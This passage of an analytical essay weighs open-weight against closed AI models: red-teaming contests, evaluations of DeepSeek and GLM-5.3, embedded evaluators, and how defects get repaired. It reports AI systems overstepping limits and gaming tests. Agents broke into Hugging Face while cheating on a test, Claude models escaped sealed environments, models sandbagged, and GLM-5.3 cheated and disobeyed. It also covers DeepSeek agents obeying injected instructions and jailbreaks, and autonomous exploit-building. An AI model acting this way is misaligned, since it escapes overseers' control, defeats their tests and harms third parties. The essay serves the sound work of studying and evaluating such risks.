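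A year later OpenAI held a larger search. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, and offered $500,000 in prizes to people who tested the smaller one. Participants had to find vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). They didn't need a laboratory, because the model can run on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

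The challenge attracted over 5,900 participants, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), in which the Munich research centre MCML celebrates its team's finish in the top 20 of more than 600 teams. Either the teams were large or, more likely, many people signed up and never submitted anything. The Munich team studied systematic weaknesses in safeguards that rely on the model's own reasoning. These counts mainly measure interest, and don't show how many reports were valid or whether OpenAI changed anything because of them.

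One participant, who blogs as ndurner, found that results varied greatly between the companies that host gpt-oss, and even from one run to the next. Several findings that had looked significant were no longer significant after proper statistical tests. Fixed weights alone don't make a test repeatable, because hosts can run them with different software and settings, and a model's output is usually partly random. To make it repeatable, outsiders have to control these things themselves, which they can at least do if they have the weights.

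Both contests support the first premise, since a prize and some publicity brought hundreds or thousands of people to examine an open model. They support the second premise less well, because in the contest with a detailed public account, a few people who learned to gather systematic evidence produced most of the findings worth paying for.

### What testers found in DeepSeek's models

Experts examined DeepSeek's models without the offer of a prize. CrowdStrike, whose finding about code for Tibet appeared above, tested DeepSeek-R1 with 121 combinations of irrelevant details and collected 250 responses for each, by running fifty tasks five times. About six combinations would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, so the Tibet figure on its own is weaker evidence than it seems. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, had a similar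 effect, which is more convincing. A smaller version of R1 often showed even stronger biases.

CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. R1 sometimes planned the whole program in detail in its written reasoning, then answered only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, without any filters that DeepSeek's app or online service might add, so it could conclude that the model itself had learned to refuse. Someone testing only the app could have counted the refusals but couldn't have told whether they came from the model or a filter.

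Even with the weights, researchers couldn't tell why the model behaved this way. To find out, they would need to know what DeepSeek trained it on.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a broader evaluation in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, these agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

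CAISI was not neutral. The government had instructed it to examine Chinese models, and its announcement quotes the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". It also kept some of its tests private, but DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who distrusts the results can run similar tests. The evaluation doesn't show that open models are less secure than closed ones, because one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open.

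Three of the American models CAISI tested were closed, so an organisation with enough standing can find out how vulnerable a closed model is to attack. The weights mattered more to CrowdStrike, which was trying to trace where a behaviour came from.

### Which models people examine

DeepSeek, Olmo and gpt-oss were each well known, came from a well-known organisation or had prize money attached. Thousands of other models are available for download, many of them modified versions of more famous ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluating them all as an unsolved problem, because there are too many, they differ too much in design, and new ones keep appearing. Hugging Face can struggle even to identify the models on its platform that break its rules.

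Evaluations of the leading open models also have gaps. A thorough evaluation of an open model should cover how it behaves after someone deliberately retrains it to be harmful. To the authors' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running such a test before releasing it.

Scrutiny of open-source software was similarly uneven. Uneven scrutiny may be a little less harmful for models, because related models share flaws. The smaller version of R1 had the same biases as the full one, so people who examine a famous model also learn something about its descendants. They may even learn something about its competitors, because weaknesses that researchers find in open models sometimes affect closed ones too. But examining the original model would never reveal any flaw that somebody added while modifying it.

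### Whether outsiders can detect failures in closed models

Outsiders identified the problem with the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, as Casper and colleagues recall in their 2026 paper. They did not need the weights because the behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations. The July 2026 letter claimed that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, which is clearly false for some failures.

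Outsiders can also test models through queries on a huge scale. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long public contest with 22 models, whose names they hid from participants. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to make the models do something harmful, of which 62,000, or about one in 29, succeeded. That is far more failures than participants submitted in the Olmo contest, but Gray Swan counted individual successful attempts, while the Olmo panel wanted systematic failures.

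However, a list of the failures that outsiders detected leaves out any they missed. Taylor and colleagues' auditing game indicates what may be missing. If a model deliberately does badly on a test, people who see only its answers may conclude that it lacks the ability. The letter's claim is more plausible for this kind of failure, which is also where access to the model's internals could help most.

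Other failures happen before a model reaches the public. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two from 2026. OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems. Neither customers querying a finished product nor people who downloaded its weights could have discovered these incidents, because the evidence was in the companies' records of what the agents did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident and documented it with Redwood Research, another non-profit. The letter is right about the problem in cases like these, but open weights would not have solved it.

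### Deeper access without publication

Outsiders could do much of what they can do with weights without receiving a copy. Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper describes several ways to arrange this. A company could offer researchers an interface that runs their experiments on the model, including experiments on its activations, and returns only the results. Some results would allow a clever user to reconstruct the weights, so the company would have to refuse certain requests, and somebody would have to settle disputes over which to refuse. Alternatively, auditors could work with the full model in a secure room on the company's premises. Other industries offer precedents: the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely see confidential accounts under contracts and laws that punish leaks.

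| Form of access | Can outsiders study activations and retrain the model? | Can they see the training data? | Who can look? | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Only as far as the company offers it | No | Customers | Yes |
| Research interface or secure room | Yes, with some limits | If the developer agrees | Selected researchers | Yes |
| Evaluators inside the company | Yes, under agreed terms | Often, at least in part | A few selected people | Yes, subject to the agreement |
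| Open weights | Yes | No | Anyone with the skill and hardware | Not for copies already downloaded |
| Fully open model | Yes | Yes, or a detailed account of it | Anyone with the skill and hardware | Not for copies already downloaded |

People who test closed models without an invitation may face legal trouble. McGregor and colleagues point out that security researchers and software companies took decades to develop a culture in which hackers can report a vulnerability without fear of prison. They ask for similar protection for people who test AI models independently, including when the company has no programme for receiving reports. This protection would let more people test closed models, but they would still see only the outputs.

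The closest thing to full access without publication of the weights began in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Later that month, the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary document at the White House agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

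On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had moved into its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have desks, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. They may not see customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or, in most cases, the models' architecture, because METR also works for other companies. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can ask them to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks too much has been removed, it may say so publicly.

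OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, as the blogger thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess whether tough testing brings out such behaviour and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. People who had only the weights could make some progress on both questions. Apollo will also assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded such behaviour and whether models have tried it during internal use, which outsiders could not do without OpenAI's training records and logs.

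In one respect, these evaluators can see more than any number of people who download a model. But there are only six of them at Anthropic, and six from Apollo at OpenAI. A handful of evaluators with similar training may well overlook the same problems and, like the researchers in bug bounty programmes, eventually stop finding new ones. Good access also doesn't make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to make sure that we can learn much from test results about behaviour outside the specific settings of the test.

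### The case against access by permission

Supporters of open weights reasonably reply that a company can refuse, narrow or withdraw access. Casper and colleagues similarly wrote in 2024 that developers have strong incentives to limit what external auditors can see unless the law requires otherwise. The 2026 arrangements give some support to this worry.

METR is the only organisation on the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators on the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish their results, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't censor a finding just because it is unfavourable,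 and Apollo can explain how any missing information affects its conclusions. Still, thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access and hopes they are only a first step.

Evaluators also depend on people inside the company who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. But if Balesni is right that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, the dismissals have made this kind of access less useful, whatever the reason for them.

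Money can weaken evaluators' independence too. Before METR arrived, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they evaluate.

People who have downloaded a model's weights face none of these restrictions. They don't need anyone's permission to test it or publish what they find, and the developer can't punish them by taking the model away. CrowdStrike did not have to ask DeepSeek before investigating how the model treats Falun Gong, and DeepSeek would very likely have refused. This advantage of releasing weights matters most when the findings would embarrass the developer.

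This advantage is limited, because developers also decide whether to release a model's weights. A company that publishes one model's weights can keep the next model closed and withhold the training data for both, but it can't take back the version people already have. The law could also make access to closed models depend less on developers' goodwill. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but banks can't refuse to let them in. A similar requirement for AI companies would let evaluators stay when their findings were unwelcome, without anyone having to publish the weights, but far fewer people could examine the models than after an open release.

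## Whether a model's defects can be repaired and the repair reaches its copies

After outsiders find a defect, someone has to repair it, and the repair has to reach the copies in use. Any programmer could read the few lines of code that fixed Heartbleed and see why they worked, but a model has no faulty lines to correct.

### Ways to repair a model

The usual way to repair a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. This changes a great many weights slightly. Nobody can predict the effects by reading these changes, so the repairer has to test the new model, and the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check.

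*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard tests can miss harmful changes caused by fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a small open-weight model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 questions about Taiwan with the censored answers that DeepSeek-R1 gives. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more answers on other sensitive topics and sometimes skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. Yet its scores on three standard tests of mathematics and science hardly changed. The researchers introduced this defect on purpose, but a repair made the same way could also have side effects that these tests would miss.

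A more precise method is to change a single piece of knowledge. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues located weights that helped a language model recall where the Eiffel Tower is, and altered them so that the model placed it in Rome. In later tests of such methods, related facts that should also have changed often didn't. To remove a whole subject, researchers use unlearning, which means training the model to do badly on questions about it. Casper and colleagues conclude that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it.

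A deployer can also add a filter without changing the model. For insecure code, the filter could scan everything the model writes for known kinds of vulnerability. Filters are cheap, and customers of a closed service can use them too, because they don't require access to the weights. But they can block harmless requests, and a badly connected filter can make matters worse, as the organisers of the Olmo contest discovered. A filter also protects only the system its deployer has built around the model.

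Retraining deals with the cause. The developer removes or corrects the training data responsible for the defect and trains the model again. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For a medium-sized model with 32 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, that is

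6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Retraining the model on a processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 800,000 hours, so at $2 an hour the computing alone would cost about $1.6 million. Fine-tuning it on 40,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 1/150,000 as many operations. Retraining can also fail. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a data-filtering mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

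| Repair | Who can do it | Cost | How to check it | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Anyone who can read the code | Usually a programmer's time | Read the changed lines and run tests | Other code that relied on the old behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights, good examples and enough hardware | Low for small models, high for the largest | Ask many questions, on and off the topic | Accuracy and behaviour on other topics |
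| Removing knowledge | The same people, with more specialised skills | Similar to fine-tuning | Ask in many different ways, then try to recover the knowledge | Related knowledge |
| Outside filter | Any deployer | Low, plus a little for every request | Test harmful and harmless inputs | Harmless requests |
| Retraining | Anyone with the data, the code and the money | Up to the full original cost | Test the whole model again | Anything the old model did well |

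### Contributions and forks

Open-source projects have two ways to turn one person's repair into something others can use. In a pull request, an outsider proposes a change, which the maintainers review and may merge into the original. Intel and AMD, for example, regularly send changes to Linux so that it runs well on their chips, which benefits everyone who runs Linux on them. Anyone whose change is refused, or who wants to take the software in another direction, can start a fork, an independent version built from the same source. Apple built Darwin, the core of its operating systems, from open-source code in this way.

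A contributor to a software project can predict what a change will do. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that doing the same for an open-weight model would require understanding the training data and being able to experiment with it. Someone might notice that a model overuses the word "delve" and guess that the data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but could not confirm this from the weights.

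One objection to forks is that training compresses the data and permanently loses some of it, so nobody can recover the full data with certainty from the weights. Outsiders can adjust the weights they have, but they can't rebuild the model with different data or a different design. If the original developer releases a better version, outsiders have to redo their adjustments. Deployers who find a deep flaw may therefore have to ask the developer to fix it, as they would with a closed product.

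The argument about forks seems a little too strong. People can fine-tune a model in ways its developer never intended and publish the result without permission. Some also merge models by combining the weights of two or more versions, although Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that merging was much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. An outsider could also send the developer corrected examples to include in the next round of training.

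None of these is as easy to check as a pull request, however. A maintainer can read a stranger's ten-line patch and reject anything suspicious, but can only test a stranger's new weights, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger would probably pass the tests. The maintainer can read training examples, but nobody can tell from reading them exactly how they will change the model.

### Perplexity's repair of DeepSeek-R1

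The best-known attempt by a third party to repair an open-weight model began soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Users noticed that R1 avoided questions on subjects politically sensitive in China. Naseh and colleagues confirmed that the behaviour was in the weights, and collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but three other models had accepted as safe. R1 refused only 2.7% of them outright. For the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard answer favourable to China.

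The American search company Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts in several languages, trained R1 further on them and published the new weights as R1-1776. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, reports that human and automated judges checked the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, and that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as before. However, Perplexity did not disclose the sources of its corrected answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

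The repair clearly succeeded in one respect. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to R1-1776 through Perplexity's service and found no censored answers. An outsider had removed a defect that the original developer probably did not want to fix, which no customer could have done with a closed model.

But the new answers may have been less accurate. On 600 of the questions, the researchers compared R1-1776 with the original R1, which they had got to answer by other means. They had two OpenAI models pick the more factual answer. One picked the original in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one example, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that he had only signed. The judges were models and had to choose one answer each time, so the percentages don't show how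 many mistakes either version made. Still, they are a reason to doubt that removing censorship leaves accurate answers in its place.

A second problem appeared with quantization, which deployers often use to run a model on cheaper hardware. It stores each weight with fewer digits, which should make the model slightly less precise but not change which topics it discusses. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776. At its original precision of 16 bits per weight, the model discussed the Tiananmen protests and other sensitive subjects. At 8 bits, it refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit version had answered, with the same stock apology as DeepSeek's model.

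Perplexity had missed this too. It had tested the unquantized model during development but was serving the quantized one to customers, as one of its engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues. Perplexity had fixed its service by 8 April 2025. Outsiders had found a defect in the repair and the company had corrected it, as proponents of the many-eyes argument would expect. But the correction did not fix the copies that people had already downloaded and quantized.

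The repair was also expensive enough that few outsiders could have made it. Naseh and colleagues considered further training of a model with nearly 700 billion parameters beyond academic budgets. A volunteer can write a software patch because it mostly takes skill and time, but a repair to one of the largest models needs someone to fund it. Perplexity had a commercial reason to want an uncensored R1.

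### Repairing a fully open model

A fully open model avoids much of Nobel and colleagues' objection, because anyone can change its data or design and retrain it. Rager and colleagues used this openness to check their method for finding the topics a model refuses to discuss. They tried it on Tülu 3, a model from Ai2, and compared the results with the published data that had taught the model to refuse. They found about 83% of the topics. They had no such list for Llama or DeepSeek-R1.

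Someone who wanted Tülu to stop refusing one of those topics could find the relevant examples, remove them and repeat only the last stages of training, which is fairly close to editing source code. A defect is harder to repair if it comes from the trillions of tokens used in the first stage, because it may be impossible to tell which documents caused it, and testing a guess could mean paying for another training run. Developers who publish intermediate versions of a model, as Ai2 does with Olmo, make such tests cheaper, because researchers can restart from a version saved before the suspect data was added.

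Publishing the data makes a contribution much easier to review, but doesn't make a retrained model as predictable as patched software. Even with everything about Olmo public, the panel at DEF CON dealt with the model's unreliable legal advice by changing only its documentation.

### How far a patch spreads

Software patches often take years to reach the copies in use. Log4j is an open-source library that Java programs use to log their activity. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a community member's feature that contained a serious vulnerability, later called Log4Shell. An attacker who got a program to log a certain piece of text could make the program fetch and run the attacker's code. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, but somebody else made it public before the maintainers had released a fix.

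*Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes the response to a flaw in Log4j, which was part of thousands of other software packages. There was no list of the organisations that used Log4j, so many had to search their own systems to find out if they were affected. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

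Later figures support this expectation. Dark Reading's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* (2022) reports that 41% of Log4j downloads from Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, were still vulnerable versions between 4 February and 10 March 2022. Cloud Wars put the share at about a quarter a year after disclosure. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* put it at 13% by late 2024. In 2025 it was still about 13%, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads.

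The last of these figures comes from Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025). Sonatype runs Maven Central but also sells tools for managing such components, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its figures count downloads, which measure patch uptake imperfectly, because one automated system may download the same file thousands of times and a neglected server may never download anything again. But measurements of programs in use gave a similar result. In late 2024, the security company Contrast Security found vulnerable versions in 12% of Java applications, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*.

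People keep downloading old versions because they copied a version number into a project years ago and never changed it, or because another component brings in Log4j without their knowledge. Even fewer people update when the new version isn't a simple replacement. When a flaw in version 2.6 of Commons Lang, another Java library, became public in July 2025, the fix was available only in the incompatible 3.x series. Moving to 3.x means rewriting a lot of code, and in the following months 99.88% of the downloads Sonatype counted were of the vulnerable version.

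Replacing an AI model may often be more like moving from Commons Lang 2.6 to 3.x than like updating Log4j. A company that has adjusted its prompts and filters to one model has to retest everything with the next, because behaviour it relied on may have changed along with the defect. Even though Log4Shell was a famous emergency with a free and fairly simple fix, the share of Log4j downloads that were vulnerable seems to have stopped falling at around one in eight.

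### Derived copies of open-weight models

When a developer corrects an open-weight model, existing copies and the models others have derived from it do not change. A fine-tuned or quantized model is usually a separate file made from the old weights, so its maintainer has to repeat the work on the corrected parent, and that maintainer may be a student who has moved on to other work.

Many models are derived from other models. Laufer and colleagues examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the links between them. One of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized, the kind of copy in which Perplexity's repair failed.

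These descendants account for much of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 21% of downloads on Hugging Face go to fine-tuned models, 16% to models trained further on large amounts of text, and 4% to quantized ones. About 7% go to models derived from other derived models. A correction to the original would reach those only if people passed it on at each step.

Laufer and colleagues studied how well licences and documentation pass from a parent model to the models derived from it. In about 15% of some 320,000 parent–child pairs, the licence had changed, often to a more permissive one, even though some of the original licences require anyone who passes on the model to keep the terms. The child's documentation was about half as long as the parent's on average, and about 30% of derived models had documentation labelled as automatically generated. The study did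 not cover whether corrections are passed on, and good figures on this seem to be lacking. But if people often drop legally binding terms, they are unlikely to pass on warnings about defects much more reliably.

Defects don't always pass from a model to those derived from it, either. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples from R1, and Naseh and colleagues found that these censored no more than 0.3% of the questions that R1 had censored. But Rager and colleagues found that one of the six, the 70-billion-parameter model, refused many topics sensitive to the Chinese government. The two groups used different questions and tests for refusal, which may explain the disagreement. A deployer who reads that R1 has a defect can't safely infer whether a model derived from it does too, and would have to test the exact copy they intend to run.

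By November 2025, Hugging Face had 11 fine-tuned and 12 quantized versions of R1-1776, and people had downloaded R1-1776 itself about 57,000 times in a month. The site listed it as one of 285 fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1. The repair reached people who chose R1-1776 or a model derived from it, but not those who chose any of the other 284 versions.

### Withdrawing a closed model

The developer of a closed model can get a fix to every user in a day, while Log4j's maintainers have not managed to do so in years. When OpenAI withdrew the excessively agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it first changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. It then restored the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. None of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of weekly users had to install anything. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight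 model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

The third premise was also easier to satisfy, because OpenAI could go back to an earlier version that worked instead of repairing the model. Deployers of an open-weight model can go back to an earlier version too, but each has to learn of the problem and decide to switch.

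However, the same central control had delivered the faulty update to everyone a few days earlier. With an open-weight model, cautious deployers could have kept the old version until others had tested the new one. Users also can't veto a change that OpenAI considers an improvement, even if they disagree. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored the old model for paying customers within days because so many people complained. Some of them missed the warmth that others had called sycophancy.

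### From LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion 1.5

One defect can be traced from its discovery to the copies in use. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions, for training image models. Anyone could download the list and check what was on it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included 3,226 links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, or roughly one in 1.8 million.

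Nobody could have found the abuse material in LAION-5B by looking through the images, and collecting it would have been illegal. Thiel used scores that LAION had published with the links to pick out the images most likely to be abuse material, and compared them with databases of known material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped confirm the results. Many-eyes review was useful here because an independent researcher with the right skills and partners found something the dataset's makers had missed. The discovery still took more than a year and a half, even though LAION-5B was one of the best-known datasets in the field.

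LAION withdrew the dataset within days. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations. People who already had the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the entries that had been removed. Because a dataset is a list of separate entries, they could repair their own copies without breaking anything else, much as they would by applying a software patch.

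By then, developers had trained models on the old data. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator that Runway released in October 2022, was trained on part of LAION-5B. Deleting links from the list did not change the model's weights. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing versions of the model that lacked added safeguards. Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but others had already copied and modified the model, and they kept sharing it.

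Replacing the model with a cleaner one would not have solved the whole problem either. Thiel thought the illegal images had probably influenced the model, but that it could also combine what it had learned about children with what it had learned about sexual activity from legal images. Stability AI, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, had filtered sexual images much more strictly for version 2.0 in November 2022, but many users stayed with version 1.5, some because of what the filter had removed. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators of this kind have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse.

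Openness made it possible to find the images and clean the dataset. If LAION had been a company with a private collection, Thiel could not have examined it, and later developers might have gone on using the same links. But because Stable Diffusion's weights were also open, no one could withdraw the model. Open data with closed weights would have been better for this defect, because Thiel could still have searched the list and Runway could have switched the model off for everyone.

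## Dangerous capabilities that cannot be withdrawn

Runway could delete its own copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but not the copies that other people wanted to keep. Critics of open release expect the same problem with models that can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They can accept that many competent people will examine an open-weight model and soon discover that it is dangerous, but object that the discovery comes too late to withdraw the model.

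### The objection in five steps

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues outlined the risks and benefits of highly capable open models in 2023. Two years later, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, wrote that open-weight models "come with no undo button". In full, the objection goes like this:

1. Some AI models can help people cause serious harm.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.
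3. Anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards.
4. Someone who wants to cause harm has no reason to replace that copy with a safer version.
5. So discovering the danger after release does not remove it.

The objection applies to dangerous capabilities but much less to defects, which deployers want to repair. It also doesn't prove that releasing a model does more harm than good. The harm might be small, other tools might make it possible anyway, or defenders might gain more than attackers. A supporter of open release can therefore accept all five steps, but anyone who does can't expect a dangerous capability to go away because many people are examining the model.

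### Amodei's statement

On 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter in support of open weights, Dario Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website. Some people had accused the company of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei denied that it had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

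His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. That could happen whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model may be one it keeps secret. Open weights matter for his second fear, that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He argues that developers can hardly apply safeguards to open models or monitor their use, and can't withdraw them.

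Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might do so, at least for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

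Amodei's proposal could stop particular open-weight releases, though it would not ban open-weight models as a category. A closed model might pass the tests because its developer keeps filters and monitoring in place, while an equally capable open model might fail if the testers assume that somebody will strip its safeguards. The proposal could therefore hurt developers of the strongest open models, and it might benefit Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. That is a good reason to look for independent evidence about the dangers.

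### What GLM-5.3 can do

Such evidence soon became available. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, announced a model called GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned that the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

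Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that the model could build complete exploits without human help, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that in a test on the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the two models were about equally good at this task.

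Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws that nobody had reported. In one experiment, it took a day and less than an hour of a researcher's attention to find several flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researchers ran these experiments on isolated machines and reported the new browser flaws to the maintainer.

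The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* is sceptical of the report. It points out that Anthropic sells closed models, is considering a stock market listing, and released two new models within days of Amodei's call to slow down. It also finds the weak safeguards unsurprising, because people already share many open models with their refusals removed. It adds that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power.

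The cost of computing is an obstacle for an amateur, but less so for a government or a well-funded criminal group, and the smaller version needs less computing. If it is common knowledge that people can remove an open model's refusals, that supports the third step of the objection. Anthropic's commercial interest matters more, because the company chose and ran the tests.

But other evaluators reached similar conclusions. CAISI, the American government centre that had evaluated DeepSeek's models, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI isn't neutral about Chinese models either, though it had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate how good this one was.

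The security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated cyberattacks based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In those three it moved between machines in a simulated network, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

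Irregular also found a reason that some tests of this kind may overstate a model's skill. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code, the model often remembered the original code, which helped in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model wouldn't have this advantage with unfamiliar code. Memory is less likely to explain the discovery of previously unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's experiment.

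In another test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did. This is a defect even for a criminal, who would also want a model that follows instructions. Irregular's report could help Z.ai fix it in a later version, which most deployers would probably welcome. But Z.ai cannot use the report to take the model's attack skills away from people who want them.

A public report that a model is good at hacking may even help attackers choose which model to use. A public report of a software vulnerability also informs attackers, which was Rescorla's worry, but it usually leads to a patch. In this case the evaluators probably revealed little, because Z.ai had itself published the model's scores on two tests of hacking skill, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

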